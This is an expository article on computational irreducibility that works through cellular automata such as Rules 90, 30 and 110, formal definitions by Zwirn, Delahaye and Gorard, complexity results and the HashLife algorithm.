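# Computational irreducibility and replacing abstractions with brute-force simulation

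## Rules, simulation and shortcuts

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no way to find its later states with substantially less work than running it. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, proposed the idea in the early 1980s after experimenting with very simple programs whose output looked random. Even with a better theory, finding out what such a process does at step one million requires going through a million steps.

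Most human prediction relies on abstractions instead of simulation. People forecast eclipses and tides accurately using concepts that leave out nearly everything about the moon and the sea. Whether a mind with far more computing power would still need such concepts depends partly on which processes can be predicted with these shortcuts. Cellular automata are the usual starting point for studying this, because their rules fit on one line and anyone can check the results by hand.

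### A rule with a shortcut

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together in steps, following one fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. In the simplest kind, the grid is a single line, infinite in both directions, and every cell is either black (1) or white (0). A cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule specifies the new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight new colours as a binary number.

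In Rule 90 the new colour of a cell is its left neighbour XOR its right neighbour. XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. From a single black cell the pattern begins like this, with white cells everywhere outside the digits:

```
row 0          1
row 1        1 0 1
row 2      1 0 0 0 1
row 3    1 0 1 0 1 0 1
row 4  1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

Producing rows by applying the rule once for every step is called step-by-step, or brute-force, simulation. It always works, but Rule 90 also has a shortcut.

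XOR is addition that keeps only the remainder after division by two, so 1 + 1 gives 0. Pascal's triangle also grows by adding two neighbours to get the entry below them. The pattern of Rule 90 is therefore Pascal's triangle with odd entries in black, even entries in white, and an extra white cell between adjacent entries. The entries of row n are the binomial coefficients C(n,m), the number of ways to choose m things out of n, where m starts at 0 at the left edge and C(n,m) is 2m cells from that edge.

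So far this only replaces one laborious calculation with another, because the numbers are large. C(1000,8) has twenty digits, and the middle entry of row 1000 has three hundred. But the colour of a cell depends only on whether the number is odd, and the French mathematician Édouard Lucas published a test for that in 1878: C(n,m) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary position where m has a 1. Nersissian (2026) builds a calculus for cellular automata on this test in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*.

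The cell for C(1000,8) is sixteen places in from the left edge of row 1000. In binary, 1000 is 1111101000 and 8 is 0000001000. The only 1 in the second number lines up with a 1 in the first, so C(1000,8) is odd and the cell is black. This check doesn't require computing rows 1 to 999. The cell for C(1000,4) is white because 4 is 0000000100 in binary, and the binary form of 1000 has a 0 where 4 has its 1.

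The reason behind the test takes only a little algebra. C(n,m) is the coefficient of xᵐ when one multiplies out (1 + x)ⁿ. Squaring 1 + x gives 1 + 2x + x², and if even coefficients count as zero this is just 1 + x². Squaring again gives 1 + x⁴, then 1 + x⁸, and so on up. Since 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, the polynomial (1 + x)¹⁰⁰⁰ has the same odd coefficients as

(1 + x⁵¹²)(1 + x²⁵⁶)(1 + x¹²⁸)(1 + x⁶⁴)(1 + x³²)(1 + x⁸).

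Each term in the expansion comes from picking either the 1 or the power of x from each bracket. A power xᵐ appears once if m is a sum of some of those six numbers, and otherwise not at all. Since 8 is one of the six, x⁸ appears. Six brackets with two choices each give 2⁶ = 64 black cells in the row, out of the 2,001 that the pattern has reached by then.

Running the full pattern to row 1000 takes about a million cell updates. Simulating only the cells that can affect the one in question still takes nearly 9,000. Lucas's test compares ten pairs of binary digits for row 1000, and would compare twenty for row one million. The test is a shortcut, meaning a method that gives a later state, or an answer about it, with much less work than simulation.

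### A rule without a known one

Rule 30 differs slightly from Rule 90. The new colour of a cell is its left neighbour XOR (the cell itself OR its right neighbour), where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. If the cell and its right neighbour are both white, the new cell copies the left neighbour's colour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour to the left neighbour.

From a single black cell, the first step gives three black cells. The second gives 1 1 0 0 1. To get the centre of row 3, take the three middle cells of row 2, which are 1, 0 and 0: the OR of the last two is 0, and 1 XOR 0 is 1. For the centre of row 4 the three cells above are 0, 1 and 1, so the OR is 1, and 0 XOR 1 is 1. Doing this for every cell gives the first five rows below the starting cell:

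```
                              centre
row 0            1              1
row 1          1 1 1            1
row 2        1 1 0 0 1          0
row 3      1 1 0 1 1 1 1        1
row 4    1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1      1
row 5  1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1    1
```

The centre column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram (2019) reports in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the column does not start to repeat in its first billion steps, and he offers prizes for answers to three questions about it, including whether a shortcut exists. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an independent website about the problem, listed all three as open in October 2026. For now, the way to find the centre cell of row n is to run the rule, which takes about n² cell updates, so going ten times further down the column takes about a hundred times as many.

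The OR in Rule 30 matters because it breaks a property that Rule 90 has. Rule 90 is additive: the pattern that grows from two black cells is the XOR of the patterns that would grow from each cell alone. One can therefore split any starting row into single black cells, run each separately and combine the results with XOR. Since every cell produces a copy of the same triangle, one formula covers every starting row. Rule 30 is not additive, even for a single step. Two adjacent black cells become 1 1 0 1. Each alone would become 1 1 1, and the XOR of those two triples, offset by one cell, is 1 0 0 1.

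*Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) describes the OR as a latch. Once one input is 1, the other makes no difference, whereas changing either input of an XOR always changes the result. The paper's example is a row with two black cells separated by one white cell. Under Rule 90 the middle cell stays white for ever, because the pattern is symmetrical and the XOR of two equal colours is white. Under Rule 30 it turns black at the third step.

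If neighbouring cells p, q and r are written as 0s and 1s, Rule 30 sets the new value of the middle cell to the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by two. Wolfram observes that dropping the product qr gives Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. When Rule 150 starts from a single black cell, its centre column is entirely black. In the column beside it, the colour in row n, counting the starting row as row 1, depends only on whether n written in binary ends in an odd or even number of zeros.

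Parts of Rule 30's pattern are still regular. The colours repeat along lines parallel to its right edge. The eighth such diagonal, counting the edge itself as the first, repeats every 32 steps, and Nersissian writes its colour in row n as the XOR of the parities of C(n+10,14), C(n+1,9) and C(n,16), each found by Lucas's test. This formula is a shortcut for that diagonal, but the centre cell of row n lies on diagonal n + 1, so the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step, and each diagonal needs its own formula. Nersissian distinguishes the work of using such a formula from the work of finding it, and even a short formula can take a great deal of work to find.

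### Abstraction

The best-known cellular automaton is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised in 1970. It runs on an infinite two-dimensional grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

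Those rules don't define any moving objects, but a certain arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Someone who knows this can predict that a glider will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps without updating any cells, provided nothing else gets in its way.

"Glider" is an abstraction, a description that leaves out most of a system's detail but still supports correct predictions about some of its features. A planet's orbit is a more familiar example. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, but an astronomer can predict where it will be next year by treating it as a single point going round the sun. Six numbers then describe the orbit. Five fix the size, shape and orientation of an ellipse, and the sixth gives the planet's place on it at some known moment.

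The prediction goes as follows. Let M be an angle that grows at a steady rate, by one full turn per orbit, and let e be the eccentricity, a number between 0 and 1 for how elongated the ellipse is. Johannes Kepler's equation

M = E − e sin E

then gives a second angle, E, which fixes the planet's position. Whole turns make no difference to M, so the calculation for a thousand orbits ahead is as short as the one for next month. This is the two-body problem, one of Wolfram's examples of a system with an exact solution. With three bodies pulling on each other there is no formula of this kind.

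An abstraction saves work by reducing what one has to keep track of, while a shortcut saves work by skipping steps. This example uses both, but either can occur without the other. Lucas's test is a shortcut that drops no detail, since it gives the exact colour of any cell. Astronomers who need to include the pull of the other planets use an abstraction without a shortcut. They still treat each planet as a point, but they move the points forward in small steps of time, so they are simulating a handful of points instead of 10⁵⁰ atoms.

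The limits of an abstraction also depend on the question. Treating a planet as a point works very well for calculating the date of an eclipse, but it can't help predict rain. Over long enough periods, even its orbital predictions start to fail, because tides in a real planet slowly change its orbit.

### Compute

How much a reasoner needs abstractions depends partly on its compute. A reasoner is a person, a machine or anything else that makes predictions, and its compute is the number of elementary operations it can carry out. What counts as elementary is partly a matter of choice. For a cellular automaton the natural unit is one cell update, so the first million rows of Rule 30 take about a trillion operations. A machine that did a billion updates a second, one after another, would finish in about seventeen minutes.

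More processors would speed up the simulation, up to a point. The cells within a row do not depend on each other, so many processors can update them at the same time. But each row depends on the one before it, so simulating a million rows step by step takes a million updates in order, however many processors share the work. Serial compute counts only operations that must happen one after another, and a reasoner can have an enormous amount of total compute but too little serial compute.

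Human astronomers have to treat the Earth as a point because they can't track every atom. A reasoner with vastly more compute might be able to simulate the atoms directly, without using the idea of a planet, an ocean or a storm. But a formula that replaces a million steps with twenty comparisons would be useful however much compute the reasoner had. Could a reasoner with enough compute drop its abstractions and simulate instead? If it kept some of them, would they be the ones humans use?

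## What computational irreducibility means

Rule 30 may have no shortcut, or it may have one that nobody has found yet. Determining which is true requires an exact definition of "no shortcut". Wolfram's definition was informal, and making it exact has been difficult.

### Wolfram's claim

Isaac Newton remarked in 1684 that, unless he was mistaken, no human mind could capture the motions of many planets in exact laws that allow easy calculation. But according to Wolfram Science's *History* of computational irreducibility, people mostly blamed failed predictions on inadequate models rather than on the difficulty of working out what the models imply.

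Wolfram at first assumed that cellular automata with simple starting rows would produce fairly simple patterns. He recalls in *My work on cellular automata* that he began to study such rows systematically in 1984, when he printed detailed pictures of Rule 30 and other rules. About a month later, he first described computational irreducibility in the *Scientific American* article *Computer Software in Science and Mathematics*.

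Wolfram's short paper *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) gave a reason to expect irreducibility. He argued that a shortcut works when its calculation is more sophisticated than anything the system itself does. But every calculation runs on a computer, which is also a physical system. A computer can't be more sophisticated than itself, so it can determine its own future behavior only by carrying it out. Wolfram concluded that irreducibility occurs wherever a physical system can act as a general-purpose computer. He also expected it in many chaotic systems that can't act as one, since a system may be unable to run some computations and still have no shortcut for those it does run.

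In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram calls a system irreducible when predicting it takes "almost as many steps of computation" as the system's own evolution.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

In the book, Wolfram derives irreducibility from a much broader claim that he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. The obviously simple ones produce patterns that repeat or nest, like the triangles within triangles of Rule 90. According to Wolfram, there is essentially one highest level of sophistication, and almost all other processes reach it rather than ranging over many levels.

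Systems at that level are universal, meaning they can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting state. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another of the 256 elementary rules, is universal. Wolfram holds that universality is common, and that universal systems perform equally sophisticated computations from simple starting states, such as a single black cell.

To predict a system in general, a predictor has to reach the outcome before the system does. Wolfram argues that this requires more sophisticated computations than the system performs. If the system's computations are already at the highest level of sophistication, no brain, computer or mathematical method can do this, so the system is irreducible and there is no general shortcut for predicting it.

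Wolfram also argues more directly that universal systems are computationally irreducible. A universal system can emulate any other system, including one used to predict it, so a predictor that always outran the universal system would have to outrun itself.

Emulation takes time, which limits this argument. Suppose the predictor always finds the system's state at step n in n/100 steps, and the system needs 10 steps to emulate one of the predictor's. By emulating the predictor, the system could work out its own state at step n by step n/10. The predictor could then predict that run in n/1000 steps, and repeating the trick would eventually bring the time below what it takes to read the question, which is impossible. But if emulating one step takes 1,000 steps, the emulated prediction arrives at step 10n, after the system has already reached step n, and there is no contradiction. So the argument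 rules out only predictors that work on every starting state and whose speedup exceeds the slowdown from emulation.

The argument from the principle has a similar weakness. Sophistication in this sense concerns which computations a system can perform, not how quickly it performs them, so a slow universal computer is as sophisticated as a fast one. In 1985 Wolfram noted that different universal computers seem to differ only by polynomial factors in the resources they need for large problems. That limits the gap, but it still allows for a predictor that takes n steps where the system takes n², which would be very useful.

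The principle is also not a theorem. Wolfram describes it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, and he accepts that some aspect of it could turn out to be wrong. He also found one class of systems whose behaviour looks complicated but has a shortcut. He strongly suspects such systems are very rare, but their existence means that nobody can tell whether a process is irreducible just by looking at the pattern it produces.

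### Why the simple definition fails

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that a common summary of irreducibility is not literally true. The summary is that step n can be reached only by going through steps 1 to n − 1.

For example, swapping black and white everywhere turns Rule 30 into another elementary rule, Rule 135. A program could start Rule 135 from a single white cell on a black background, run it for n steps and flip every cell at the end. It would then have row n of Rule 30 without having produced any of Rule 30's earlier rows. Under the literal definition, Rule 30 would be reducible, even though the program saves no work.

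Zwirn and Delahaye state the problem generally. One algorithm could step through states that each differ slightly from the true ones, and a second could convert the last of these into the true answer, but the combination should not count as a shortcut.

They also rejected a definition based on speed alone, under which a process is irreducible when no program finds its nth state faster than simulation. This captures only part of the original idea, because a program might take as long as simulation while doing something entirely different. They wanted a definition that requires any program that finds the nth state to follow roughly the same path as the process. This would also imply the limit on speed.

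### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

One formal definition of computational irreducibility uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols one at a time on one or more tapes. The state of a process at step n is called f(n). For a cellular automaton, f(n) is the whole of row n.

Simulation can be defined precisely using an enumerating machine. An enumerating machine for a function f is a Turing machine that, given n, writes f(1) through f(n) in order. The same machine must work for every n. Otherwise, the fastest program for any given n would just print a stored answer. An enumerating machine is efficient if no other enumerating machine for f is faster by more than a constant factor as n grows. An efficient machine for Rule 30 takes roughly n² steps, about as many as there are cells to update.

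A machine M that takes a different route still approximates an enumerating machine if, on its way to the answer, it writes intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order, and some other machine P can quickly turn each rᵢ into f(i). In the Rule 135 example, rᵢ is row i with its colours inverted, and P flips them back.

"Quickly" is relative to the average time the computation spends on each step of the process, which is about n for Rule 30. In the 2011 version, P's time had to grow more slowly than this average. That was too strict, because row n has 2n + 1 cells and P needs at least that long to write them, so even flipping the colours would have been too slow. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) relaxed the condition to let P's time grow in proportion to T(n)/n, where T(n) is the time the fastest program of any kind takes to compute f(n).

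The function f is computationally irreducible if every Turing machine that computes it uses such an approximation. In other words, any program that finds the nth state must produce intermediate results from which one could easily extract each earlier state.

The theorem is that if f is irreducible, no machine that computes f(n) for every n can be faster than an efficient enumerating machine, except by a constant factor. The proof is short:

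1. Take any machine M that computes f. Since f is irreducible, M writes r₁ to rₙ on its way to the answer.
2. Change M so that each time it writes an rᵢ it pauses, uses P to compute f(i), writes f(i) down and then carries on. The changed machine lists f(1) to f(n) in order, so it is an enumerating machine.
3. There are n pauses, each taking time of order T(n)/n at most, so together they add time of order T(n). M itself takes at least about T(n), because no program is faster. The changed machine is therefore slower than M by a constant factor at most.
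4. No enumerating machine beats the efficient one by more than a constant factor, so M can't either.

Zwirn later distinguished two strengths of irreducibility. Suppose f is irreducible for every n, and g is a function whose odd-numbered values are f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, while its even-numbered values are all 1. The even-numbered values of g are trivial to predict, but the odd-numbered ones are as hard to compute as the values of f. Zwirn calls f strongly irreducible and g just irreducible, because the limit on speed holds for g at infinitely many n but not at all of them.

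Zwirn also had to assume that a fastest program exists. Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some functions have no fastest program, because for every program that computes them there is a much faster one. These functions are artificial, and he sets them aside.

The proof is easy because the definition already includes the condition that is hard to establish. To apply the theorem, one has to show that every possible program follows the path of the process, including programs nobody has thought of. Zwirn and Delahaye did not show this for any function, but they listed some candidates, including 2ⁿ written in base 10, n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), the nth prime number, Rule 30 and Rule 110.

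Three of these are not irreducible. Writing out all the powers of two up to 2ⁿ takes on the order of n² steps, since the last alone has about 0.3n digits. Repeated squaring with a fast multiplication method reaches 2ⁿ in far fewer. One can also compute n! faster by multiplying the numbers in an order that avoids producing the smaller factorials. Mathematicians have long had ways of counting the primes below a given number without listing them, so one can find the nth prime faster than by going through all the earlier ones. Rule 30 and Rule 110 remain plausible candidates, but Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, still described it as an open problem to prove that any function is irreducible in this sense.

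### Gorard's definition

*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (Gorard, 2023) defines reducibility by counting individual steps instead of comparing rates of growth. If a Turing machine takes n steps to get an answer from a fixed input, its computation is reducible when some other machine gets the same answer in fewer steps, m. The difference n − m measures how reducible it is.

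He then restates this in terms of how step counts combine. Each state of a machine is a point, and each computation is an arrow from its starting state to its final state, labeled with the fewest steps it can take. If the shortest computation from X to Y takes n steps and the shortest from Y to Z takes m, then doing one after the other gets from X to Z in n + m steps. The combined computation is reducible if there is a quicker way from X to Z, and irreducible otherwise.

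Rule 90 is an example where the counts don't add up. The squaring trick behind Lucas's test also works on whole rows, so each cell's colour 512 steps ahead is the XOR of the current colours 512 places to its left and right. The same is true for any power of two. Getting from row 0 to row 256 therefore takes one sweep along the row, and getting from row 256 to row 512 takes another, but going directly from row 0 to row 512 also takes only one. Nobody knows of a jump like this for Rule 30.

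In category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such arrows, a functor is a map that respects the way arrows combine. Gorard concludes that irreducibility is functoriality, since step counts add up exactly when the map from computations to stretches of time is a functor. He extends this neat formulation to computations that branch and merge. It doesn't help determine whether a given process is irreducible, because one first needs the smallest step count for every arrow. In his worked example, a tiny Turing machine that runs for four steps, the labels count the machine's own transitions, which would add up even if a quicker machine existed.

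### Related ideas

Irreducibility is different from undecidability. A question is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Whether a starting pattern in the Game of Life will eventually die out is undecidable, but whether it has died out by step 1,000 is decidable, because one can run it for 1,000 steps and check. The colour of Rule 30's centre cell at row one million is also decidable, because a computer can find it by running the rule, even if there is no quicker way. Wolfram connects the two ideas by letting time go to infinity. Simulation can show what happens at any given step, but if there is no shortcut, there may be no limit on how long one has to wait to learn a pattern's final fate.

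Chaos makes a system hard to predict when its starting state is known only approximately, because small errors in that state grow rapidly. Some chaotic systems still have an exact shortcut for computing later states. One is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If the starting number is sin²θ, the next is sin²(2θ), then sin²(4θ), and after n steps it is sin²(2ⁿθ). By contrast, when Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, its starting state is known exactly, and the difficulty of predicting it lies entirely in the computation required.

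A process can produce random output and still be reducible. For example, if coin tosses set the colour of every cell in a starting row, and each cell then copies its left neighbour at each step, the colours at any one place form a perfectly random sequence. But the colour there after n steps is the starting colour of the cell n places to the left, so it can be found without running the steps in between.

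Incompressibility concerns the length of programs, not their running time. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a string is incompressible if that program is about as long as the string. Most strings are incompressible. Fewer than one in a thousand binary strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The first million colours in Rule 30's centre column are very compressible, because a short program can contain the rule and the number one million. But as far as anyone knows, running that program still means working through every row.

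In 1988, Charles Bennett introduced logical depth, a measure of this combination of a short program and a long run. A string's logical depth is roughly the time its shortest program takes to print it, though the full definition also allows slightly longer programs. A record of coin tosses is incompressible but shallow, since its shortest program contains the whole record and only copies it out. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, its centre column is probably compressible and deep.

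Zwirn and Delahaye considered using depth to define irreducibility, so that an automaton would be irreducible if the depth of row n kept reaching the order of n². They decided against it because depth is a property of one string, and the shortest program may be different for each row, whereas irreducibility concerns what a single program can do for every n. For example, if a process outputs only a 0 or a 1 at each step, no single output can be deep, but finding the digit for step n might still require running the whole process.

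Ordinary computational hardness concerns how the time to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. There is no fast published method for finding a divisor of a very large number on an ordinary computer, but one can test the possible divisors in any order, or all at once with enough processors, because no test depends on the result of another. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, point to another difference between hardness and irreducibility. The usual complexity classes don't apply to a machine with one fixed input, but one can still ask whether its run has a shortcut.

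### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in 1997 to explain emergence, the appearance of large-scale properties that seem to come from nowhere. He calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from a system's small-scale rules and conditions but can be derived only by simulation. The British emergentists of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries made a much stronger claim, that some arrangements of matter brought new forces into being.

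The glider gun in the Game of Life is an arrangement of live cells that produces a new glider every 30 steps. The rules fully determine this, but someone who read them and looked at the arrangement would not foresee it.

Zwirn's *Explaining Emergence* divides emergence into an objective part, computational irreducibility, and a subjective part, surprise, which depends on how many steps a person can follow in their head. Zwirn suggests that a being able to run a few thousand steps almost instantly would probably not find the Game of Life surprising, but would meet the same difficulty with longer runs unless its capacities were infinite. On this view, more compute increases the number of steps at which surprise begins, but doesn't create a shortcut to the result.

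### What the definitions leave open

Whether a process has a shortcut can depend on the kind of computer. To check whether a word reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape needs time proportional to the square of the word's length, while a machine with two tapes needs time proportional to the length. Zwirn and Delahaye's method for simulating an elementary cellular automaton takes about n³ steps on one tape, because the head has to travel back and forth between rows, and about n² steps on two.

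If a machine with many tapes takes t steps, some one-tape machine can do the same job in at most order t² steps. That difference matters here, though it doesn't for many purposes, because going from n² to n steps would be a large saving for anyone who wants a whole row of Rule 30. Zwirn therefore uses machines with at least two tapes. Gorard uses one tape and argues that this loses no generality, because of the t² bound. That argument fits poorly with a definition on which saving a single step makes a computation reducible.

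There is also no agreement on how much computation a shortcut must save. Wolfram notes that one can always speed a system up, at least nominally, by writing a new rule that does several steps at once, but the new rule is more complicated, so there may be no real gain. A rule that does ten steps of Rule 30 at once depends on 21 cells, so its table has about two million entries instead of eight. Wolfram contrasts this with the dramatic savings typical of reducible systems, but his phrase "almost as many steps" leaves the cases in between undecided. Zwirn and Delahaye ignore constant factors, so they would not count a method that was always a thousand times faster than simulation as a shortcut, even though it would make a great difference in weather forecasting.

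Whether an automaton is irreducible may depend on how much of its state one wants. Writing out row n of Rule 90 takes at least about n steps, because the row has about n cells, but Lucas's test finds the colour of a single cell with far less work. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition for automata concerns whole rows, whereas Wolfram's prize question about Rule 30 concerns one cell in each row.

A claim of irreducibility can concern one run or a whole class of runs. Wolfram's argument about universal systems covers all starting states together, so many of them may still have easy shortcuts. Zwirn and Delahaye fix the starting state and consider every n. Gorard's definition applies to a single input, for which a machine with the answer built in will almost always be faster. The question is meaningful for one run only if the size of the machines being compared is limited. Wolfram set such a limit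 for certain Turing machines with four states and two colours. He searched all of the roughly four billion machines of that size and found none that could do the same computations faster.

Langton's ant shows how much the choice matters. The ant moves around a grid of black and white squares, turning right on black and left on white, and changing the colour of each square as it leaves. On an all-white grid, its path looks random for about 10,000 steps, then it repeats the same 104 moves for ever, building a straight track. Zwirn mentions the ant as a possible case of irreducibility, but on this grid it can't be one by his definition, because once the track begins, a little arithmetic gives the ant's position at any later step. Somebody still had to run the first 10,000 steps to discover the repeating pattern.

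## What has been proved about processes without shortcuts

Nobody has proved that Rule 30 lacks a shortcut. Computer scientists have proved that some broad classes of problems have no shortcuts, and that others have none if certain widely believed assumptions are true. One of the most heavily used of those assumptions turned out to be false in October 2026.

### The time hierarchy theorem

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. Their time hierarchy theorem implies, for example, that some problem can be solved in slightly more than n² steps on inputs of length n, but not in n² steps. The same is true of n³, 2ⁿ and any other reasonable time limit. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

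The proof constructs a program that disagrees with every fast program:

1. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another's text as its input. Let D be a program that receives the text of a program P, of length n, and runs P on P's own text for n² steps.
2. If P answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no". In every other case D answers "yes".
3. Suppose some program Q always finishes within n² steps and always gives the same answers as D. Give both of them the text of Q. D runs Q to the end and then gives the opposite answer, so they disagree after all.

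D takes more than n² steps because it has to emulate P and count the steps. On a machine with several tapes, this multiplies the time by roughly log n.

The theorem makes part of Wolfram's argument about universal systems exact. Suppose a method could determine whether any program, on any input, has stopped by step t, for any t, in about t^0.99 steps. The theorem shows that some problems take about 2ⁿ steps to solve on inputs of length n. Applying the method to a program that solves one of these problems would give the answer in about 2^(0.99n) steps, which contradicts the theorem. So no general method can predict the outcome of programs faster than running them, even by this small a margin.

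This leaves open which programs resist fast-forwarding. D was built only to disagree with other programs, but the theorem also applies to some more natural problems. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position in chess, generalised to an n-by-n board, is as hard as any problem that takes exponential time, so no program can do it in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of n. However, this result concerns all positions on boards of all sizes. The theorem doesn't help with a single rule running from a single starting state, as in the Rule 30 problem.

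### Rule 110

Rule 110 is universal, but that alone doesn't make it hard to predict, because the emulation could be very slow.

In Rule 110, as Cook (2009) describes it in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. To emulate a Turing machine, Cook encodes the machine and its tape in a starting row that has one repeating pattern on the left, another on the right and a special pattern between them. Small moving structures, like the gliders in the Game of Life, carry out the computation by colliding.

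In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that this emulation takes only polynomial time, and therefore that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Researchers had assumed that the emulation took exponential time, in which case a predictor could have skipped nearly all of Rule 110's steps and still been no faster than the Turing machine.

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can solve much faster, in time proportional to some power of log n, where n is the size of the input. Predicting Rule 90 is in NC. The processors can simultaneously use Lucas's test to find which starting cells affect the one in question, then combine the colours of those cells in pairs until one remains, which takes ten rounds for a thousand colours.

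A problem is P-complete if it is in P and translating any other problem in P into it takes little computation. If a parallel computer could predict Rule 110 as quickly as it can predict Rule 90, it could solve every problem in P that quickly, and P would equal NC. Most computer scientists believe that P and NC are different, but nobody has proved it.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that because Rule 110 is universal, finding a cell at row N requires simulating every step in sequence. Neary and Woods's result doesn't show this. If P and NC differ, no parallel method takes only a power of log N steps, but one might still take √N. P-completeness also doesn't rule out an ordinary computer finding the cell with much less work than the roughly N² cell updates of direct simulation.

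Rule 110 also has an unconditional limit, though a weaker one. According to the figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Rule 110 takes on the order of t² log t steps to emulate t steps of a Turing machine. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, this implies that no method can always determine in much fewer than √N operations whether a given pattern has appeared by step N. Shortcuts remain possible in the large gap between √N and N² operations.

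### Rule 30

Rule 30 has no comparable result, because nobody has shown that it is universal. Wolfram suspects it is, but he points out that it has no obvious moving structures like the ones used in the Rule 110 proof. Even a proof of universality wouldn't settle whether Rule 30 is hard to predict when it starts from a single black cell.

Wolfram's three prize questions all concern the centre column that grows from that cell:

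- Does it ever start to repeat?
- Are black and white equally common in the long run?
- Does finding the nth colour take at least on the order of n operations?

Researchers have made the most progress on the first question. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns can both end up repeating. Her argument relies on running Rule 30 sideways. A cell's new colour is its left neighbour's colour XOR a function of only the cell and its right neighbour, so anyone who knows two adjacent columns can work out the column to their left, then the next one, and so on.

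Suppose two adjacent columns both repeat every p steps from row N onwards. Then every column to their left does too. The pattern spreads by only one cell per step, so a column far enough to the left is white until well after row N + p. Because that column repeats from row N, it must stay white forever. But the left edge of the pattern is always black and eventually reaches every column on that side, which is a contradiction. Nobody has extended this argument to a single column.

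The evidence on the other two questions comes from running the rule. Among the first billion colours, 500,025,038 are black and 499,974,962 are white. Every possible sequence of up to 22 colours appears in the first 59 million. Wolfram has also tried statistical tests, which showed no departure from randomness, and neural networks, which failed to predict the column.

Long runs can be misleading, however. Wolfram found a four-colour cellular automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps, then settles on one colour for at least a million more. He also notes that the digits of successive powers of 3, written in base 6, follow a cellular automaton rule exactly and form a complicated pattern. Yet repeated squaring gives the nth power in about log n multiplications.

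Almost nothing has been proved about the third question. Direct simulation takes about n² operations, and the only obvious lower limit is about log n, the number needed to read the digits of n. Wolfram says nearly all known lower limits on particular computations are weak ones of this sort.

*Rule 30 Resolved*, which its author posted online in March 2026, presents a solution based on an "energetic framework", but its central result depends on extra stability conditions. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler still counted all three questions as open seven months later.

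### Speeding up any computation

Every computation can be sped up somewhat, including irreducible ones. According to the linear speed-up theorem, also from Hartmanis and Stearns, a Turing machine with several tapes can be made faster by any constant factor, apart from the time it takes to read the input. The faster machine packs many symbols into one, so each of its steps replaces many of the original machine's steps. This requires a much larger set of symbols. For example, packing ten binary digits into one symbol requires 1,024 different symbols.

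This makes any sufficiently long computation reducible by Gorard's definition, which counts individual steps, but not by Zwirn and Delahaye's, which ignores constant factors.

HashLife, an algorithm that Bill Gosper published in 1984, simulates the Game of Life exactly but never computes the same block of cells twice. This can speed up the simulation by far more than a constant factor.

HashLife relies on influence traveling at most one cell per step. An 8-by-8 block alone therefore determines the state of its central 4-by-4 square two steps later. HashLife computes this result once, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same block appears again anywhere on the grid.

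It then uses small blocks to advance larger ones. For a 16-by-16 block it proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the block into nine overlapping 8-by-8 blocks and look up the centre of each, two steps later. Together these nine results form a 12-by-12 square.
2. Cut that square into four overlapping 8-by-8 blocks and look up their centres in the same way. The four results form the central 8-by-8 square of the original block, four steps later.
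3. Store this result too, for use in 32-by-32 blocks.

Doubling a block's width doubles the length of the jump but adds only thirteen lookups for each new block. A block 2¹⁰⁰ cells wide jumps 2⁹⁸ steps (about 3 × 10²⁹). If the pattern contains few distinct blocks of each size, the work grows with the number of doublings rather than the number of steps. Golly, a free program that uses HashLife, ran a Turing machine built from Life cells to roughly generation 6 × 10²⁷ in under thirty seconds on a 2 GHz processor.

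HashLife does badly on patterns that keep producing new blocks, because its table of results fills the computer's memory and looking things up takes longer than updating the cells directly. No improvement to the algorithm could let it jump ahead quickly on every pattern. The Game of Life can emulate any Turing machine efficiently, so a method that always made such jumps would violate the time hierarchy theorem.

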